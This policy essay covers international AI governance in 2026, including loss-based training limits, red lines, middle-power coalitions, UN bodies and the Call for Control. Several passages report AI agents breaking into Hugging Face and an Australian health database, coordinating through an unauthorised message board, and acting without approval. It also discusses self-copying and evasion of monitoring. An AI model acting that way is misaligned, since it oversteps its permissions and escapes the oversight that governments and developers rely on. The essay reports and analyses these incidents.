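Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments in reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

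In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into methods it didn't restrict. Still, halving the speed would give testers and legislators much more time.

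Companies also measure loss on different data and in different units, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not comparable. A shared text would solve part of the problem if testers measured loss per character instead of per token, since each company divides text into tokens differently. The text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. Unless a model is open-weight, outsiders would usually need the developer's help to run the test, because companies rarely sell access to the version from before reinforcement learning.

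Kaplan would add three other measures: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors based inside the companies would check all three. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking AI's share of research and the oversight of its agents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also thinks these two deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

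This combination would be harder to evade, but a capability score is available only after the developer has paid to train the model. A loss limit could stop a large training run from starting, because developers can forecast loss fairly well beforehand. Pachocki had also suggested using loss together with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. They have not yet agreed on a number for any of these measures.

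### Why states find it easier to forbid uses

Governments have had more success agreeing on red lines that forbid particular uses of AI than on safety thresholds. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither text is legally binding, but China accepted both. It agreed to the second six months after it had stayed out of the Seoul pledge on thresholds.

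Bans on misuse don't require anyone to measure the model. A government can outlaw the use of AI to make nerve gas without knowing how good a model is at chemistry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids making it. A ban on a capability requires a test and a threshold. It also takes the capability away from legitimate users, since a hospital's security team needs the same skill at finding software flaws as a criminal does. Developers and their home governments therefore lose much less from a ban on misuse.

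Vague wording also makes agreement easier. Governments can agree to reject "mass surveillance" while each decides for itself what the phrase covers. A numerical capability threshold leaves less room for differing interpretations.

Regulators can enforce a ban on certain uses of AI only after someone breaks it. That may be enough for fraud, where a court can punish the offender and sometimes recover the money, but it is no use against an engineered pathogen that has already spread.

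Red lines can also forbid behaviour, such as copying itself without human approval, the model behaviour that worried the ministers in Seoul. Testers can watch for this before release, and a single clear case would show that a model had crossed the line. But proving that a model will never do it is as hard as clearing Astra was, because a model may behave well in 3,000 tests and badly in an unfamiliar situation.

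### The political obstacles

These technical problems explain why nobody has an exact and durable threshold, but they don't fully explain why governments missed their own target date. Companies had the same science and summit to prepare for, and several published safety frameworks just before it. Those frameworks were vague, but governments could have published an equally vague draft and improved it later.

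One political obstacle is that government-ordered pauses would make people everywhere safer but mostly hurt American and Chinese companies. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. A minister in Nairobi or Oslo can support a strict limit without harming any local frontier developer, but that support doesn't restrain developers in California.

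Governments that do host these companies tend to choose milder rules. California's governor vetoed a broader bill before signing the state's current law. That law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Disclosure rules meet less resistance than safety thresholds because developers can vary what they disclose from market to market. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can give European customers full documentation and others much less, while selling everyone the same model. A threshold that delays or changes the model is harder to confine to one country, so developers and their governments have more reason to fight it, wherever it comes from.

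Secrecy is another obstacle. To decide how much help with a weapon is too much, experts have to discuss how to make it and which steps are difficult. Governments classify much of that knowledge for good reason, and they will not share it with 27 other countries. Intelligence agencies may also want models that are good at breaking into computers. A government could therefore support a limit on what criminals can get from AI but oppose one on its own agencies. This fits the Seoul ministers' decision to mention only non-state actors.

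Countries without a frontier developer also worry that a threshold could become a reason to shut them out. Once everyone agrees that a model above the threshold is dangerous, its home government can cite the agreement when it restricts exports. The American restrictions of June 2026 made this a realistic possibility. A government in India or Brazil might reasonably ask for guaranteed access before it agrees to any threshold, and the United States would then have to give up some control over exports.

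Governments also rank harms differently. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's, which found that their categories of harm do not match. California's duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has no direct counterpart in the EU's law. The same comparison found no way of adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. A country whose citizens lose money in thousands of minor AI scams would notice that gap more than a missing threshold for biological weapons.

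Chatham House, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it. The incidents of July 2026 were an early test of this, and the Paris Call that followed four months later contains no threshold. A worse accident might push ministers to agree on a threshold, but they would be choosing the number in a hurry, probably with that one accident in mind.

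## Could a group of middle powers act without waiting for Washington and Beijing?

Talks on a safety threshold have stalled partly because the United States and China, which host the frontier developers, would both have to accept one. A smaller group could start without them by setting conditions for selling in its members' markets, building a frontier model together, or accepting one another's tests and preparing jointly for an accident. The best-known statement of the general idea is Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's speech at Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the summary on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, he argued that middle powers can still shape outcomes in an era of great-power rivalry "by acting together".

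### What came of Carney's speech

AI was only one of Carney's concerns. President Trump was threatening allies with tariffs and pressing Denmark to give up Greenland, according to Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney’s speech to World Economic Forum*. But Carney also warned against having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the largest cloud companies, and writers on AI took up the phrase. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, used it to argue that Britain and Canada should work together to put AI to practical use. In March 2026, Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* listed clearer red lines, transparency guidelines and standard incident reports as things a coalition might achieve within two years.

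Governments moved more slowly. In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). At a meeting in Ottawa in June, an adviser complained that the Davos speech had led to little. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes the adviser, who was anonymous under the meeting's rules, as saying that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". That week, at the G7 summit, Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the message of the Davos speech.

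In the autumn, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Carney to ask for support for a new plan to regulate AI. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). Carney also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Canada signed the Paris Call in November, and nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

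In Shenzhen, Carney suggested common methods of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). He had met President Xi Jinping the day before, but Canada's account of their talks included no mechanism or timetable. After ten months, the speech had helped to produce several statements of intent and a group of leaders who respond to one another quickly, but no rule that any developer has to follow. The stability body was still a proposal.

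### Conditions for selling to the group

The most direct step a group of middle powers could take is to set conditions on developers' access to its markets. *Middle powers in AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such market-access laws could influence developers if middle powers coordinated in passing them. Under a shared law, any company selling frontier AI in a member state would have to report serious incidents and let an evaluation body test its models.

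A milder version would apply only to public contracts. Brookings recommends binding, reciprocal procurement, in which governments commit to buying AI from one another's firms. This would give those firms reliable early customers, revenue they can borrow against and data from real use. Brookings's aim is to build up the members' own industries, but governments could also write safety conditions into the contracts. Defence offers a precedent for buying across borders. Canada was the first country outside the EU to join the bloc's SAFE programme, which lets its firms bid in a market that RUSI puts at £150 billion.

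An invented example shows how a developer might respond. Suppose it has 100 billion dollars in annual revenue, including 20 billion from the group. Half of its revenue pays for the computing power and staff needed to serve customers, so leaving the group would cost it 10 billion dollars a year in profit. Testing and reporting would cost 500 million. If the group also demanded stronger safeguards, the developer could build them into the one model it sells everywhere or spend another 2 billion on a separate version for the group.

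| Condition (invented figures, billion dollars a year) | Cost with one model for everyone | Cost with a separate version | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and incident reports | 0.5 | not needed | Comply |
| The same, plus safeguards that drive away 2 percent of customers | 1.5 | 2.7 | Change the model everywhere |
| The same, plus safeguards that drive away 10 percent of customers | 5.5 | 3.5 | Sell the group its own version |
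| Tests, reports and a pause in training that loses 25 percent of all sales to rivals | 13 | not possible | Withdraw, and lose 10 |

With these numbers, the group could easily obtain tests and reports, and perhaps some safeguards. It could not obtain a long pause, because the developer would lose less by giving up a fifth of its market than by accepting one and losing a quarter of its sales everywhere.

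A developer's decision to stay depends heavily on the size of the market. Leaving a country with 1 percent of its sales would cost the developer only 500 million dollars in profit, no more than the tests would, so it might not bother to stay. If government contracts made up a tenth of the group's market, they would be worth a billion dollars a year in profit, enough to justify testing but not a separate version. Real developers would also look beyond one year's profit, and might leave at a loss to discourage other countries from copying the rule or stay at a loss to keep a rival out.

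### When would the group back down?

The group must also weigh its own gains and losses, and the result is less reassuring. Suppose members value the extra information and safety at $5 billion a year. If this one developer left, most of its customers would switch to a competitor and lose little. But if the US government withheld all American models, members might lose $30 billion a year by using the next best models. Suppose also that retaliatory American tariffs would cost them $15 billion.

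If members put the chance of tariffs at 20 percent and the chance of a complete cut-off at 5 percent, their expected loss is 4.5 billion (3 billion from tariffs and 1.5 billion from a cut-off), and the rule is just worth having. If the chance of tariffs rises to 30 percent, the expected loss is 6 billion and the rule is no longer worth having. Nobody can estimate those chances to within ten points, and the loss from a disaster that testing might prevent is even harder to estimate. The cut-off of June 2026 also showed that Washington can withdraw a model whose developer would gladly have kept selling it.

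Retaliation need not involve AI. In an interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht says the United States could apply pressure through tariffs on unrelated goods, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. Leicht also recalls that American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks with Britain on a technology deal.

Washington could also persuade members to leave one at a time. If a country with 6 percent of the developer's sales accepted an American offer and left, the group's share would fall to 14 percent, and the developer would lose 7 billion dollars in profit by withdrawing instead of 10 billion. Testing and reporting would still cost much less than that. A group that expects to lose members should therefore begin with conditions that cost developers little, which are also the least likely to provoke the United States.

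### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

People outside the group would benefit if developers applied the group's conditions everywhere. When companies do this with EU rules, lawyers call it the "Brussels Effect". The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Companies rebuilt how they collected, stored and processed personal data to comply with it, and then had little reason to run a second, weaker system for other countries.

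Christoph (2026), whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that AI rules will spread in the same way. A provider can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, so it costs little to produce less documentation for other countries. But Christoph allows that rules for frontier models may eventually require changes to the model itself, in which case EU requirements could shape practice if they came early enough.

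Iradukunda (2025), also as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, takes the opposite view of the EU's Code of Practice. On this reading, the Code's safety measures apply throughout to the model rather than to the product built around it. Adapting the model for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Both are probably right, but about different duties. A developer cannot protect a model's weights from theft in one market only, since a thief who steals them in California can use them against Kenya. If testers find a dangerous ability before release, the model has that ability wherever it is sold, but countries outside the group learn about it only if someone publishes the result. An incident report is only paperwork, and it benefits only those who receive it.

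Safeguards fall in between. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, every customer gets the same refusals unless the developer maintains two versions. But developers also use separate filters that check requests and answers. British testers have run frontier models with those filters off, so a developer could presumably switch them off for a region too. In the invented example, the developer sells two versions once a safeguard drives away more than 5 percent of its customers. A group that wants its rules to spread should therefore ask for protections that annoy few users, or ones that would be very expensive to limit to one region.

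### Building a frontier model together

A group that owned a frontier model would not have to bargain for access to one. Writing from a Swedish perspective, Uppsala University (2026) says that Europe's strongest available cyber capability comes from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government granted and can revoke. It adds that access to such models does not make them safe.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries gain by splitting the bill. Each can then run the model as much as its own population needs, on machines it controls.

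*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete plan for a consortium of mid-sized economies. It projects that the leading training run will cost 6.6 billion dollars in 2028, up from about 500 million in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost 20.6 billion. Member states would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers. They could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their rights to use the model could depend on how much they contributed.

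The consortium borrows that last idea from CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay in proportion to their means. "CERN for AI" is now a common name for quite different kinds of publicly funded AI laboratories. A laboratory that publishes research on making AI reliable would cost far less than one that trains frontier models and would put much less pressure on American developers. An "Airbus for AI", the other popular comparison, would have to compete with those developers for customers.

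*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June cut-off, puts the cost of a frontier model at about 500 billion dollars over four years, roughly 24 times the price of the consortium's 2028 cluster. Most of the difference arises because Leicht prices a whole company, while Abecassis and colleagues price one training run and one cluster. Leicht's total includes 275 to 300 billion dollars for secure buildings and some three million advanced chips, 65 billion for staff, 25 billion to buy existing AI firms and another 25 billion to rent computing power until the new data centres open. A further 80 billion would go on cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters' support.

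Leicht admits to not being an expert on data centres and claims only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude. A company's total spending is a better guide than the cost of its final training run, because developers run many experiments and failed attempts for each model they release. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less computing power than California's threshold, so the final run may cost less than forecasters expected, but this helps a newcomer only if it already knows what to train.

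*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot worked, and gradually absorb its members' separate projects. States would join partly to get advanced chips. The last column of the table is mostly inference.

| Proposal | Cost | Computing power | Who would run it | Effect on racing |
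|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium (Abecassis and colleagues) | 20.6 billion dollars for a leading cluster in 2028, and more to keep up | Pooled European supercomputers and planned centres of over 100,000 chips each | Independent managers under member states | One more developer, though without shareholders to satisfy |
| "CERN for AI" | Depends on whether it trains frontier models | A few shared sites | Member states, paying in proportion | Little if it does safety research; otherwise like the consortium |
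| Moonshot (Leicht) | About 500 billion dollars over four years | Three million chips, 5 to 6 gigawatts | A company, with a senior "czar" from each government | One more competitor, under pressure to catch up |
| US-led partnership (Belfield) | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | Tens of millions of chips of the 2022 generation, 5 gigawatts | The United States, allies and companies | Fewer rivals among allies; China still outside |

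Belfield's partnership would do the most to reduce racing, because it would merge competitors instead of adding another. But middle powers can't start it without Washington, and it depends on the United States wanting to share its best models with allies, which looked more likely in September 2024 than it does now.

Abecassis and colleagues expect their consortium to set off a "race to the top", in which developers compete for scarce researchers by behaving responsibly. A public laboratory could also delay a model when a company could not. But members would be paying it to keep up. If caution put the consortium a year behind, it would have failed at its main task, and finance ministers would soon object. Any later agreement to slow down would also need one more party to sign.

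### Chips, people and staying power

Computing power is the hardest thing to find. Abecassis and colleagues cite an October 2025 count of AI clusters in which the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the other G7 countries together have 79,000. Leicht's three million chips would be 38 times that 79,000, and each would be more powerful than an H100. The consortium relies on five very large European centres opening by 2027, but the European Commission did not open the tender until July 2026.

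Nearly all these chips would come from Nvidia, so the US government could stop the project by refusing export licences. Leicht suggests that members could respond by threatening to withhold lithography machines and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason for caution. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

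The consortium's case on talent is weaker than it first seems. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left Canada or France years ago and now work in California. To bring them back, a project would have to match American pay without offering shares in a company about to go public. Leicht budgets 10 billion dollars for a senior group of about 150 people. The project would also need American coding agents at first, whose makers could refuse to sell to it.

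Leicht's core coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but each would hesitate to risk its relationship with Washington. To stop members from dropping out, all would commit their money at the start and give up the right to take it back. Leicht thinks a rough first model could appear within months of the first clusters opening and a frontier model about two years after launch, but that every six months of delay would add at least 100 billion dollars to the price. Leicht does not expect this to happen, because few finance ministers would stake so much money on a technical gamble.

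In *The Future's Not Set*, a blogger writing as guywj accepts Leicht's view of the politics but not the case for spending 500 billion dollars on building a model. guywj argues that if these countries were united enough to build one, they could instead bargain together for access to American models and save the money. If the coalition collapsed, they would have learned at little expense that it could not hold. Bargaining seems the better first step, though negotiated access can be withdrawn, unlike a model on the members' own computers.

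### What public money has built so far

The best example of a working public model is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

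Apertus is also an example of countries sharing the cost of running a model. Taylor and Tan explain in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that a user's question may go to a public or commercial computer in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia. The partners did not need a treaty to do this; they offered spare capacity through a non-profit service.

Taylor and Tan admit that models like this trail far behind GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both of which newer models have since overtaken. They want middle powers to set up a joint laboratory that trains open base models and gives them away. National firms could then shift as much as 70 percent of their basic training budgets to adapting the shared model for particular uses.

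Apertus makes that plan look feasible for ordinary public services, such as translating official letters. A government could also keep such a model as a backup in case it loses access to a foreign one. But Apertus is not evidence that the same institutions could reach the frontier, which takes many times more money, staff and chips. And if a joint laboratory did get close to the frontier, giving the model away would itself be dangerous. Leicht pointed out to 80,000 Hours that an open model four months behind the best would give defenders only four months before criminals had the same abilities.

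### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition is a less demanding form of cooperation that leaves each member's law in place. A developer that has passed an approved test in one member state does not have to repeat it in the others. In the invented example, if each of the ten members ran its own test at 500 million dollars a year, the developer would pay 5 billion a year, half of what it would lose by leaving. A single test that all ten accepted would cost it 500 million.

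Members could use different legal and technical arrangements, provided these gave the same security and accountability. Liu calls this "functional equivalence". For example, Japan could act through ministry guidance and South Korea through its statute, as long as both got the same information about a model and could respond to a bad result. Small groups built on trust, which Liu calls minilateral coalitions, should find it easier to judge whether arrangements are equivalent than a body with 190 members would.

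American companies would have less reason to complain about mutual recognition of test results than about most other rules, since it would save them money. But a developer could take its model to whichever member tested least strictly, so members would need a common minimum standard and the right to stop accepting a partner's results. They would also have to require tests in the first place. Canada and Japan currently do not, so a British certificate would not spare a company any testing there.

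### Planning for a crisis before it comes

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only in a crisis. If so, the countries that already have a plan will have the most influence over what follows. A group of middle powers could prepare such a plan without anyone's permission.

Under the plan, each member would name an office that answers at any hour, and all would agree on what to report and how quickly. They would decide in advance who may disconnect a hospital or power company from a compromised AI system, and which model would replace that system. They could rehearse their response to an agent that breaks into systems in several countries, and to a sudden loss of access like the one in June. They could also keep a draft agreement on safety thresholds ready.

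This would require a few dozen officials and some exercises. Its main limit is that members could protect only their own systems. If a developer lost control of a model in an American data centre, only the company or the US government could shut it down. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control but, partly for this reason, thinks it needs the United States and China on board.

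### Should these states govern deployment instead?

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* raises a more basic objection than the price of a joint model. It argues that countries without frontier developers cannot constrain the companies that build frontier AI, and harm themselves by trying. The objection also applies to conditions on market access. If a developer has to change how it trains a model to keep an important market, Leicht says, the rule regulates development, whatever its legal label, and Washington will treat it that way.

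Leicht thinks the privacy law spread because it was technical and few politicians were watching. Companies had adapted by the time opponents organised. Presidents and voters now follow AI, so opposition forms before a rule is established. When a provision of the EU's Code becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the US government to fight it. Leicht concedes that the Code's safety chapter is well made, but doubts that it adds much to what California already requires.

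Leicht argues that the effort does political harm. American opponents can dismiss a safety rule as "European-style", which makes it harder to pass in the United States. In middle powers, advocates who ask a government to use scarce influence on a global cause lose credibility on issues closer to the national interest. The extreme example is a plan from the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, which Leicht reads as threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. The plan appears to be *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which calls for a coalition to deter any state, including a superpower, from building AI far beyond human ability.

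Leicht wants these governments to prepare for the AI models that are coming. They could strengthen police, banks and hospitals against criminals who use AI, and fund defensive technology as part of Europe's current rearmament. They could also plan for lost jobs and tax revenue. The United States can tax its AI companies and use the money to help displaced workers, but a country whose employers pay a Californian firm for AI instead of paying wages does not have that option. Leicht thinks countries could still regain influence over AI development if they first become strong enough that others need them.

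Much of this is convincing, and most of it would be worth doing even if Leicht were wrong about the rest. But Schwab and colleagues point out that duties on a model's developers and duties on its users cannot easily replace each other. A hospital, for example, cannot defend itself against a capability that nobody has told it about. Better defences therefore depend on tests and incident reports from developers, which are part of the kind of regulation that Leicht wants to play down.

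Leicht's case is also strongest against ambitious demands. A pause imposed from Ottawa or Tokyo would fail, as it does in the invented example. The case is weaker against a request for an audit report. The US government itself persuaded six companies to accept outside audits in September 2026, so an ally that asked to see the results could hardly look hostile to American industry. Some of the companies' own staff may welcome such requests. According to BetaKit, an advocate back from a trip to California told the Ottawa meeting that many people working on frontier models wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate", though this is weak evidence because it is second-hand and the people are unnamed.

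Schwab and colleagues accept that no middle power acting alone can write a treaty that binds frontier developers, but they think these states can build the "operational machinery" around such a treaty, such as evaluation bodies and channels for reporting incidents. In their view, it is not yet possible to tell from the published record whether Leicht is right, because existing inventories often list a country's laws and policies but not the duties these impose, who must meet them, or their legal force.

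## What can the United Nations or a new international agency do?

A coalition of middle powers can start work without the United States and China, but it cannot bind them. Both belong to the United Nations, as does nearly every country that uses frontier AI without building it. The UN has two new AI bodies, but neither has any power over developers. In September 2026, about twenty governments asked UN members to explore creating a stronger one.

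### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish a yearly summary, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other organisations. It ends with a summary by the co-chairs, so governments do not have to agree to anything.

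Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can demand documents from a developer. These limits probably helped the Assembly adopt the founding resolution without a vote. But when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) summarises the Panel's preliminary report. The Panel found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents. It also described the spread of AI-made sexual imagery of children, deepfake sexual violence and the environmental impact of large data centres. It counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and concentrated in companies. Schwab and colleagues found a similar imbalance in national rules.

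The Panel can also publish between its yearly reports. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a brief on AI agents that the Panel issued as the General Assembly opened in September. The brief explained how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board when they broke into Hugging Face in July. An account from a source other than the developer is useful to a government with no testers. But the brief came about two months after OpenAI had disclosed the breach, too late to serve as a warning, and the Panel has no right to see evidence that a company withholds.

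### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary, participants' views converged on narrowing the gap between countries, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating more. They also called for more investment in computing power and data, so that developing countries can build and govern AI as well as use it.

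CADE does not mention safety thresholds, weapons uplift or loss of control among the Dialogue's recurring themes. This may partly reflect CADE's choice of highlights, but timing also matters, because the Dialogue met two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and three weeks before the British institute caught agents acting without approval. Delegates who meet in New York in May 2027 will be able to consider both cases.

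The most concrete idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing governance projects instead of replacing them. Small coalitions could then start work on a shared problem, such as detecting deepfakes, and other countries could adopt the results. Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. That would include common terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that officials elsewhere can read, and evaluation methods that work in several languages.

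If Kenya and Singapore classify the same AI accident differently, neither can tell whether it is part of a pattern. Shared classifications would address this problem, but Chatham House admits that the approach cannot constrain the United States or China, and warns that a badly run version could fragment the rules further. The approach's future also depends on António Guterres's successor as secretary-general, who could neglect the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance but could not abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it by resolution.

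### Where the United States and China stand

Eleven days before the Dialogue, the US government had rejected the idea of a global framework. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, speaking at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. At the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump dismissed any international plan to control AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

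But the Center on International Cooperation also reports a limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents that week. The United States therefore seems willing to cooperate with a specific partner on a specific danger, and objects mainly to institutions that might gain authority over American companies.

China presents itself as a supporter of the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said on 31 July that China would work through the UN on major questions of AI governance, according to China Daily (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with President Xi Jinping's stance.

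This support has required little of China so far. As long as the United States refuses, nobody will ask Chinese developers to open their data centres to UN inspectors. China also had the chance to join 27 other countries in the Seoul pledge on thresholds in 2024, but did not. Its complaints are partly about trade. In a September speech to the Security Council, summarised in a Chinese-language Xinhua report (2026), Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and defended each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers. A UN framework could mean limits on dangerous models, or it could mainly guarantee market access for Chinese models.

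### The Security Council takes up loss of control

Fu spoke on 23 September, at the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise they could misuse in cyber, biological and chemical attacks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

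Before the members spoke, they heard from guest speakers Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what each guest wanted.

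| Speaker | On incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Scientific Panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman, OpenAI | Fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
| Amodei, Anthropic | A notification system for incidents that matter to global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments |
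| Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did | More open-source AI, to spread capability and control |

All four speakers wanted better incident reporting, though they disagreed about much else. Delangue, for example, thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and complained that science-fiction imagery was frightening people. Three of the four run companies that would have to supply the incident reports. Their shared support for reporting is stronger evidence of what could be agreed than another general appeal for cooperation.

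The governments disagreed more. France wanted common rules within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary stressed transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes him as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls, and wanted any international talks to be held between governments and to proceed by consensus.

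Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a useful precedent. It requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to have their frontier developers test whether their models help people build such weapons. It would resemble Amodei's proposal for narrow agreements, and it would be easier for the permanent members to accept because it need not restrict governments' own use of AI.

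Such a resolution would share the limits of Resolution 1540, under which each state writes its own law and the committee that follows progress has no inspectors. After Kratsios's speech, even a resolution this limited looks unlikely for now. The Council returned to AI on 24 November, but it discussed the use of AI alongside drones in war. *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

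### Who signed the Call for Control?

Two days before the Council meeting, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been phoning other leaders after warnings from within the AI industry. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

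The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text of the call and the 22 names attached to it on launch day. These represent 20 states and the European Commission, since the list includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, along with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The text remained open for others to endorse.

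Eleven of the first 20 states to sign are in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group is broader than the G7 but has no Latin American member. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea and Brazil were not among the first 20 either.

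The group therefore lacks the two countries that host the leading developers, as well as most of the middle powers with real leverage. The Netherlands gives it leverage over lithography machines, but no member has leverage over memory chips. Britain and France may have stayed out because they preferred their own projects, though neither government appears to have publicly explained its decision. France was preparing the Council meeting and held the Paris session in November, while British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement through the G20.

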